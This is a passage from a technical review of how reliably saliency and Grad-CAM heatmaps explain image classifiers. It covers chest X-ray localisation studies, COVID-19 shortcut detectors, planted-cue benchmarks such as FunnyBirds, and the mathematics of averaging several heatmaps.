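| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) | 35 | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 120 | 50.7% | 71.8% |
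| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 177 | 50.1% | 87.0% |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 10 | 39.2% | 100.0% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 29.0% | 85.0% |

Grad-CAM did worst on lung lesions and pneumothorax. Lesions can be small, and a pneumothorax is often a thin strip at the edge of the lung, so the coarse grid of the last feature maps may partly explain this. But these results come from only 14 and 10 images, respectively. For consolidation, Grad-CAM had the higher hit rate, and the two groups of radiologists matched only about half the time, so the reference is uncertain for vague findings.

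Grad-CAM's high score for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Gosai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the grid square where the finding was most prominent. For enlarged hearts it consistently chose squares in the centre of the image, and its hit rate was 89.1%, almost the same as Grad-CAM's.

### How much of the score comes from position

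Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect for several findings. Qiu turned each CAM or Grad-CAM map into a box, then moved the box, without resizing it, to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the image. The best-performing of these three placements became the control for that finding. A map can be said to locate the disease only if its own box does better than this control.

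The first test used 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on images from ChestX-ray14, a large American collection. A method's box counted as correct if the area it shared with the radiologist's box was at least 10% of the total area the two covered. Averaged over eight findings, CAM on a DenseNet-121 was correct for 48.4% of boxes and its control for 37.1%. Grad-CAM was correct for 53.3% and its control for 36.3%. So a box of the right size in a standard position was enough to achieve most of either score. On a related measure, a fixed box was right for every enlarged heart. Of the other seven findings, CAM reliably beat its control on two and Grad-CAM on four.

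On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's boxes did slightly worse on average than the same boxes moved elsewhere. The three radiologists showed that the task was possible by beating their controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison. CAM and Grad-CAM beat theirs on two or three. The radiologists had an advantage because the test included only findings that both groups had marked.

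### Eight methods on two diseases

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They tested how well the maps located these abnormalities, whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps.

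To score location, they treated each pixel's brightness in the heatmap as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the disease. Suppose the brightest 100 pixels include 40 of the 200 pixels inside the disease's outline. Precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, is 0.4, and recall, the share of the outlined area that is marked, is 0.2. Lowering the brightness threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the score.

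The simplest control was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, a single picture used for every patient. On pneumothorax it scored 0.142. Of the saliency methods, only the region-based XRAI did significantly better, at 0.224. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average picture, and the other four did worse. A U-Net, a network trained on the outlines, scored 0.404. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519, the average picture scored 0.465, and every other saliency method scored lower.

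The table gives the collections on which each method passed. For the last two columns, a pass means a structural similarity above 0.5.

| Method | Located disease better than average picture | Changed enough with random weights | Similar maps from two networks of one design | Similar maps from two designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| SmoothGrad | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
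| Integrated gradients | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Integrated gradients with smoothing | neither | pneumonia | neither | neither |
| Guided backpropagation | neither | both | pneumonia | neither |
| Grad-CAM | neither | both | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided Grad-CAM | neither | both | both | pneumonia |
| XRAI | both | neither | both | pneumonia |

The randomisation column reverses several of the 2018 results described earlier, with guided backpropagation passing and plain gradients failing on pneumothorax. The threshold partly explains this, because Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomisation changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430, just below its threshold of 0.435, and guided backpropagation passed with 0.355, below 0.359. Plain gradients failed with 0.250, above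 0.239. These margins are too small to rank the methods. Guided backpropagation also passed only after the whole network had been randomised.

XRAI located disease best and gave the most consistent maps, but it failed the randomisation test on both collections. On pneumothorax, its maps for a trained network and a fully random one had a similarity of 0.814, compared with 0.643 for two trained networks. XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them, so much of its consistency probably comes from the X-ray itself. Similar maps from two networks are therefore weak evidence that the maps describe either network.

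### Why overlap is not faithfulness

Arun and colleagues point out a limit of their own location test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a tube in the image suggests a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the area the radiologist outlined. If a network recognises pneumothorax by the tube, a faithful heatmap should mark the tube and miss the outlined area. It would then score worse than a heatmap that marks the outlined area but misrepresents what the network used.

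The same problem affects the low hit rate for pneumothorax in the Saporta study. Grad-CAM may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have used something other than the collapsed lung. The hit rate can't distinguish these explanations, so it can't show whether the heatmap or the network needs improving.

Qiu compared overlap and faithfulness directly, using a combined map called PACE. It multiplies the CAM map by a second map, which marks places that look unusual compared with the same place in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that has never seen a diagnosis. To measure faithfulness, the experiment computed each map's rank correlation with an occlusion map on a 16-by-16 grid. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

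| Map | Boxes with at least 10% overlap | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The combination located disease best but was the least faithful description of the classifier. It was also the least faithful on the two other networks and on CheXlocalize. This is expected, because the second map contains information that the classifier never had. Combining maps can help a doctor find disease while making it harder to learn why the network reported it.

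Even the gain in location depends on how the box is drawn. Qiu kept the pixels above half of each map's range and drew a box around the largest connected piece. PACE fell to 42.0% with a box around the piece containing the map's peak, and to 44.0% with a box around all the pieces, below both of the other methods. CAM and Grad-CAM changed by about two percentage points or less. The choice matters much more for PACE because the product of two maps tends to break into separate pieces.

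### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the X-ray

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made this too easy, because the positive X-rays typically came from one source and the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the films, would then predict the label perfectly.

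The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on 408 positive X-rays and 112,120 negative ones. The positives came from an online repository that had collected them from scientific papers and other websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Performance also fell sharply when the network was trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

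A fall in accuracy at a new hospital could have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers checked two. Simpler networks generalised no better, so the complexity of DenseNet-121 did not explain the fall. X-rays in scientific papers may also show clearer signs of disease than those of ordinary patients who test positive. But the gap in accuracy remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Shortcuts were therefore the most likely explanation, though these checks did not identify them.

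The researchers made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative X-rays from the training data as baselines. Each map therefore shows why an image scored differently from those X-rays. A black baseline would have hidden the effect of any black corners on the score.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the heart's outline and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19. The maps helped the researchers identify shortcuts the network might be relying on, but couldn't show which features of a corner or a diaphragm affected the score.

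**Generated images.** To see what distinguished the two classes, the team trained two image generators, $G$ and $F$. $G$ turns a negative X-ray into one that looks positive, and $F$ does the reverse. The team also trained two networks to tell the generated images from real ones, which forces the generators to reproduce whatever sets the classes apart. To stop $G$ from producing an X-ray of a different patient, training also penalises the difference between $F(G(x))$ and the original image $x$.

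The generated images showed changes that a heatmap cannot show. $G$ made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. But the generators also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The borders probably differed because hospitals position patients differently.

The generators learned from the data, not the classifiers, so their images show which shortcuts were available but not which ones the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues gave the generated images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The changes together were therefore enough to reverse the classification, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs, because the generators had changed both.

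**Edited X-rays.** Last, the researchers tested individual suspected shortcuts. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In the published example, the negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, enough to raise a probability of 0.1% to 99.9%, and the positive X-ray's fell by 5.63.

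Any unnatural edit might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score as much. This control solves much of the occlusion test's problem, because the random swaps measure how strongly the network reacts to editing itself.

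They then tested the shoulders. In positive X-rays the shoulders tended to reach the upper border, and the maps highlighted them in those images but not in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all random patches did. This is probably the heatmaps' clearest contribution, since few people would have thought to test shoulder position without them.

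The researchers averaged all the images in each of the four repositories, and the averages visibly differed in their side markers and borders. This much simpler check could have raised suspicions about some of the same problems without any heatmap, as examining the training data could have in Selvaraju's experiment with doctors and nurses. But only the edits showed that a particular difference affected the classifier's output.

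A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, equally well in unfamiliar data. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, which is plausible, although they did not measure the share directly.

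In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek says that a network may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many. DeGrave adds that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent.

Some shortcuts, such as the sharpness or contrast of the whole image, have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for them using networks that can respond only to one such property. If such a network can tell positive from negative X-rays, the collection contains that shortcut. The study found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. If a network relied on contrast, its heatmap might still spread over the lungs and look reasonable.

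### Effects on clinicians' decisions

In many medical papers, doctors judge whether a heatmap looks right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly, and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They also saw the network's attention on artefacts in 9% of the maps. In those cases the network may have been right for the wrong reason. Swapping or removing the artefacts would test this.

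The most favourable result on whether heatmaps improve diagnoses comes from a study with a weak design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 scans first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always saw the heatmap on their second look at a scan, so familiarity with the scan could explain some or all of the improvement.

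The colours of a heatmap may affect how medical professionals diagnose, even though changing them adds no information about the network. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 16 medical professionals in which class activation maps in traditional colours led to higher diagnostic accuracy and greater confidence.

In an earlier study that Arun and colleagues cite, clinicians who saw both the heatmap and the prediction did no better than those who saw the prediction alone.

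Heatmaps would be most useful when the network is wrong, but the evidence for those cases is discouraging. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all types, they trusted the incorrect diagnosis 50% of the time, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best format, a box around the finding with a written report, still led to 32% false diagnoses and 20% partly false ones. No format reliably prevented false diagnoses, though with only two cases per format, the ranking may partly reflect which cases were harder.

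*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. When a deliberately biased AI system gave them predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. A map of a shortcut ought to serve as a warning in this situation. DeGrave's team could compare many maps and edit the images to test their suspicions, but a doctor sees one patient's map at a time and must interpret it.

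A network's confidence might be a simpler warning of its errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found no earlier study that tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does when a network moves to another hospital.

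## Planted cues and synthetic birds: tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can learn what a correct heatmap would look like by planting a cue in the training images and checking that the network relies on it. A radiologist's outline of a disease isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the network used.

Without a known cue, researchers can easily end up judging maps by how plausible they look. Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, compared ten methods on a network that sorts radio galaxies into two types. They ranked the maps by eye and preferred Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which highlighted the regions astronomers use to tell the types apart. The ranking depends on the network using those regions too, which they did not test.

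### Checking that the network uses the cue

A network may not use a planted cue, so a test has to check that it does. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They then tested the trained network on pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals, and it classified 97% of them correctly. The network had clearly learned the backgrounds, although this doesn't show how much it also used the animal when there was one.

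Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured reliance more directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the class linked with it, added the cue, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They treated the network as relying on the cue if it switched for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it switched for fewer than 10% for every class and every cue.

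Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, instead designed images in which only the shapes could identify the class. They drew filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and gave all six classes the same mix of backgrounds. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they had never seen, so they must have used the shapes. Even here the correct map is debatable, because the background visible inside an empty circle is part of what makes it look empty.

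*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out a trade-off in such designs. A planted cue has to be easy enough to learn that researchers can verify the network has learned it, but the images should still look natural.

### The faults that heatmaps exposed

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. They compared the maps for the birds and dogs with two references. The first assigned all the importance to the background, and for 13 of the methods the structural similarity to it was between 0.44 and 0.70. The second was the first multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without the animal, and similarity to it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The researchers concluded that the methods could reveal the background shortcut.

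The second reference is easier to score well on because it comes from the method being tested. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, had the highest score on the second reference, 0.98, but scored only 0.075 on the first.

Heatmaps helped less with other faults. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image was much like the one from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The maps may still be correct, because if a network learns to call a particular bird a dog from the bird's appearance, a faithful map marks the bird under either label.

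The team also gave pictures of clothes to a network trained only on handwritten digits. Its plain gradient maps looked fairly similar to those of a network trained on clothes (a similarity of 0.70), although their pixel rankings were unrelated (a correlation of 0.001). Someone looking at the map might not notice that the network was unsuited to the image. As in the randomisation test, guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 were replaced with random ones.

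Fifty-four people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When shown plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, they gave a median rating of 4 to a normal network and 2 to one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. People firmly rejected networks with the other faults, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions, so the maps contributed little.

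### When the user does not know the cue

The 2022 experiments addressed a harder case, in which the user does not know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of a single class. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

They tested four attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Neither avoids the problem of a cue the user doesn't know about, because the user has to think of testing the tag as a concept for the first method, or choose an image that contains one for the second.

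For the heatmaps, the correct answer marks only the planted cue. The table shows how similar the maps were to it when the image contained the cue:

| Images, cue and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
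| Dogs, tag, network relies on it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, network ignores it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also came close to the correct map when the network ignored it. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, similarity to the correct map was even higher for the network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses it, but not evidence that it does. One such test is to swap the tag, as DeGrave's team did with X-ray markers.

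Structural similarity may exaggerate the difference between the tag and blur results. A tag is small, so the correct map is mostly dark, and any map with large dark areas will resemble it. A blurred background covers much more of the image. The paper's appendix also reports a comparison with the correct map under a different name. The four methods scored between 0.49 and 0.92 on the blurred hand X-rays in that comparison, so the failure on blur is less certain than it appears from the table.

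A user who doesn't know about the cue may only look at images without it. To simulate this, the researchers used images without the tag and compared maps from a network that relied on the tag with maps from a normal network. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps gave little warning. The other methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, but this isn't a useful warning either, because a user rarely has a normal network for comparison. Arun and colleagues also found with chest X-rays that gradient maps from two ordinary networks can differ just as much.

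The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who weren't told, the median rating of a network with a shortcut was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Knowing about possible shortcuts didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating. Only people who saw concept activation results rejected the network.

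*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts after all. The two conclusions may be compatible, because a numerical measure can detect differences between explanations that a person would miss.

Choosing which images to inspect is also a problem. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* criticises studies that show participants only images containing the fault, because this assumes people would find those images themselves. If one image in a hundred carries a tag, someone who inspects 50 random images has about a 60% chance of missing the tag.

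*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method that divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of several networks across a whole dataset, which avoids inspecting maps one by one. This should work best for cues that always appear in the same place. The paper also describes earlier work that found recurring shortcuts, without knowing them beforehand, by grouping similar heatmaps.

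### Synthetic birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They could remove the evidence for a species by rendering the bird without one of these parts, which left no grey square in the image.

They also removed random parts from birds in half of the training images and labelled each picture with every species it could still show. Training therefore included incomplete birds, which avoids the main weakness of the ordinary occlusion test. When all five parts were missing, the species could be identified no better than by chance, so the background contained no cue to the species.

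The researchers added up each map's values within each part and derived three scores:

- **Correctness** compares these sums with the actual fall in the class score when each part is removed.
- **Completeness** checks whether the prediction survives when only the parts marked as important remain, and changes when those parts disappear. It also penalises maps that mark parts or background objects with little effect.
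- **Contrastivity** uses maps for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird, and checks that each map favours the right pair.

Correctness is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so unrelated orders give 0.5. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the score by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a map gives these parts 30, 40, 15, 10 and 5. The map swaps only the beak and wings, so the rank correlation is 0.9 and the correctness score is 0.95.

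The results for two convolutional networks were:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
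| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of integrated gradients on VGG16 and clearly behind on ResNet-50. The deletion study described earlier found the reverse pattern, with Grad-CAM more faithful on ResNet-50 than on VGG16. Averaging the gradients can't explain the poor result here, because Grad-CAM's weights are exact on a standard ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps locate the birds' small parts badly. This fits the difference between the networks, since VGG16's last feature maps have four times as many cells as ResNet-50's for images of the same size.

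Correctness was the weakest score overall. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10, so it often found the important parts but hardly ever ranked them correctly.

Taking the absolute values of integrated gradients reduced contrastivity on ResNet-50 from 0.98 to 0.86. The researchers suspect that this discards useful information because negative values help identify parts that don't belong to a species. Smilkov and colleagues, however, had found that absolute values produced clearer maps for ImageNet photographs.

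Even with these birds, the correct answer assumes that the parts act separately, because they are removed one at a time, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, both appear unimportant, like the two ears in the occlusion test.

### How rankings change with the task, the measure and the size of the cue

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM on data with known answers. The comparison was part of testing a new method that weights gradients by their typical size at each pixel during training. The simplest images were 8 by 8 pixels, and a network with 234 parameters had to recognise the four-pixel T or L in each. In one task the shape brightened its pixels, in another it multiplied random background values, and in a third it appeared at random positions and angles.

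Katakam also used rendered scenes of three to ten objects. A ResNet-18 classified each scene by whether metal or rubber objects dominated, and the correct map covered all the objects. The table gives the overlap between each map and the correct pixels, calculated as their shared area divided by their combined area. For the scenes, it also gives how often the map's brightest pixel fell on an object.

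| Method | Brightened shape | Multiplied background | Moving shape | Scenes, overlap | Scenes, brightest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 0.282 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 | 0.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 | 0.108 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 | 0.158 |

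On the moving shape, integrated gradients had more than twice the overlap of any other method here, but it did worse than a random map when the shape multiplied the background. On the scenes, the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders. SmoothGrad had the best overlap of the four methods and integrated gradients the worst, but the brightest pixel fell on an object far more often with integrated gradients. In another task, the label depended on an exclusive-or combination of pixel values, and no method's overlap exceeded 0.01.

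Grad-CAM failed mostly because its maps were too coarse, with nine cells for the small images and four for the scenes, which were 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging a two-by-two grid probably puts the brightest pixel near a corner, where few objects lie. Katakam advises against using Grad-CAM when its grid is coarser than the cue, but the result is weak evidence about larger photographs. The scenes are also a less certain test than the small shapes, because a network could reach the 91.5% accuracy using only some of the objects or their reflections.

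The effect of size is clearer in Aksoy's *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), which compares heatmaps from a ResNet-18 with outlines of skin lesions. Aksoy averaged the overlap over 19 brightness thresholds. For small lesions, Grad-CAM scored 0.046 and a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored 0.083. For large lesions, Grad-CAM scored higher, with 0.171 against 0.149. A version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image fell from second of the seven methods on small lesions to sixth on large ones. Higher scores on large lesions mean little by themselves, since even a random map overlaps more with a larger target, but this doesn't explain why the methods' ranking changed.

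The ranking also depended on the threshold. LIME came fourth when only pixels above 0.3 of the map's range counted, and first when the threshold was 0.7. Like the tests against radiologists' outlines, the study measures location, not faithfulness.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) likewise notes that smooth Grad-CAM maps may have an advantage when the correct region is large, because they form one connected area without the scattered noise of gradient maps.

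*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer variants. Rankings again changed with the network, and results from the convolutional network did not reliably carry over to the transformers. On the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best location scores when the target was a box around the object, but comparison with exact outlines showed that they led mostly because the box test was lenient.

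Researchers can also use known answers to check which tests of faithfulness to trust. Domeniconi and colleagues examined Average Drop, a popular test that multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. On both their shape images and FunnyBirds, Average Drop agreed less with the correct answers than any other measure they tried. A test that removes pixels in order of importance and blends the gaps with their surroundings did much better. Their own combined measure did best on the shapes and about as well as the removal test on the birds.

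### Cues without a location

Suppose a network has learned that X-rays from one hospital are brighter, and its class score is simply the average brightness of $N$ pixels:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the saliency map is uniform. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give each pixel $x_i/N$, so that map is a scaled copy of the X-ray. The bones would stand out because they are bright, and a reader might conclude that the network had used them. Both maps are correct, but neither shows that the cue is overall brightness.

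A heatmap can show where a colour or texture appears in an image, but not whether the network relied on it. If a network recognises a bird by its red wing, the map can mark the wing without showing whether its colour, feathers or outline mattered. The usual saliency map doesn't keep separate gradients for red, green and blue, and Grad-CAM combines the outputs of colour and shape detectors into one map.

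A map cannot single out a region when the blur covers the whole image, and even the blurred backgrounds in the 2022 experiments were hard to detect. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Yilun Zhou and colleagues, who found attribution methods ineffective for cues that people cannot see.

Activation visualisation could in principle show some of these cues, because it displays patterns instead of places, as in the synthesised pictures of GoogLeNet's fur and black-and-white units. Blur is harder to show because the usual penalties on fine detail make synthesised images smoother, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the smoothness came from the unit. MACO fixes the strength of fine and coarse patterns at the average for ordinary photographs, which rules out a truly blurred picture. Dataset examples would be more useful if the collection contained blurred photographs and a unit responded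 to blur.

Such a unit may not exist. Adebayo and colleagues did not test activation visualisation. They did find that concept activation, which tests for a concept in a layer's activations regardless of its location, had trouble detecting the blur even when they supplied examples of it.

The evidence for brightness is more encouraging. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a transformer trained on chest X-rays, some with artificially altered brightness. Grouping the images by how much each internal unit contributed to the output produced a clear cluster of altered X-rays. A second analysis, which looked for unusual concepts among the units, did not single out the brightness change. The cluster shows that the altered images have something in common inside the network, but someone still has to look at them to recognise that it is brightness.

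## Averaging several heatmaps into one

Someone with several conflicting heatmaps for the same prediction could average them instead of choosing one. Averaging the outputs of several models often gives better predictions than using a single model, and Rieger and Hansen (2019) applied this idea to heatmaps in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. They combined maps that different methods had made for the same class, whereas *FM-G-CAM* (Rammuni Silva and Bird, 2023) merges the Grad-CAM maps of several classes.

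Unlike the product in Guided Grad-CAM, an average keeps a region that only one map marks, though at reduced strength. Rieger and Hansen scale each map so that its values add up to one before averaging.

### Why the average beats the typical map

Suppose there is a true map $T$ for an image. Let $E_1, \dots, E_J$ be the maps from $J$ methods and $\bar{E}$ their average. The difference between any one map and the truth has two parts:

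$$E_j - T = (E_j - \bar{E}) + (\bar{E} - T)$$

Squaring both sides and adding up over the pixels gives

$$\lVert E_j - T\rVert^2 = \lVert E_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{E} - T\rVert^2 + 2\,(E_j - \bar{E})\cdot(\bar{E} - T)$$

The last term disappears when one averages over the methods, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - T\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{E} - T\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2$$

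The mean error of the single maps equals the error of the average map plus the spread among the maps. Because the spread is never negative, the average map's error is never higher than the mean error of the single maps, and it is lower unless all the maps are identical.

Averaging heatmaps cancels errors in opposite directions but keeps errors that all the methods share. For example, if a pixel's true value is 0.5 and two maps give it 0.3 and 0.6, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01. The average, 0.45, has a squared error of only 0.0025, lower than either map's. If the maps instead give 0.6 and 0.9, both are too high, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.16. Their average, 0.75, has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower than the mean of the two squared errors but much higher than the first map's.

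The identity holds for any picture $T$, including a wrong one. If $T$ were random noise, the average would still be closer to it than the typical map is. The proof therefore doesn't show that any of the maps describes the network.

Rieger and Hansen treat the spread as uncertainty about a single true explanation and assume that all the methods estimate it equally well. That is doubtful for this collection of methods. Saliency maps measure sensitivity, while integrated gradients estimate contribution, so part of the spread comes from differences in what the methods measure. It is also unclear what an average of the two represents.

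### An average that ranks the wrong pixel first

The four-pixel network shows what can go wrong. Removing each pixel in turn gives its true effect on the score, and these effects, also scaled to add up to one, can serve as $T$.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects, scaled | 0.889 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | – |
| Saliency, scaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.580 |
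| Grad-CAM, scaled | 0.571 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.183 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.286 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.596 |

The mean of the two errors is 0.882 and the spread is 0.286, so the average heatmap's error is 0.596, as the identity requires. But this is more than three times the error of Grad-CAM alone. The average ranks the bottom left pixel first, although the top left pixel supplies eight of the score's nine points and Grad-CAM correctly ranks it first. The average also keeps Grad-CAM's mistake at the bottom right pixel, at half its original size.

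The result also depends on which methods go into the average. On this image, gradient times input gives the same scaled map as saliency. Including it as a third method adds no information, but the error rises from 0.596 to 0.861 because the saliency map now counts twice. Similarly, someone who averages five gradient methods with one Grad-CAM map has in effect chosen to give the gradient methods five times the weight of Grad-CAM.

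### Discounting pixels on which the methods disagree

Rieger and Hansen's second version reduces the importance of pixels on which the methods disagree. It divides the average at each pixel $p$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the maps' values there, plus a constant $\varepsilon$:

$$A(p) = \frac{\bar{E}(p)}{\sigma(p) + \varepsilon}$$

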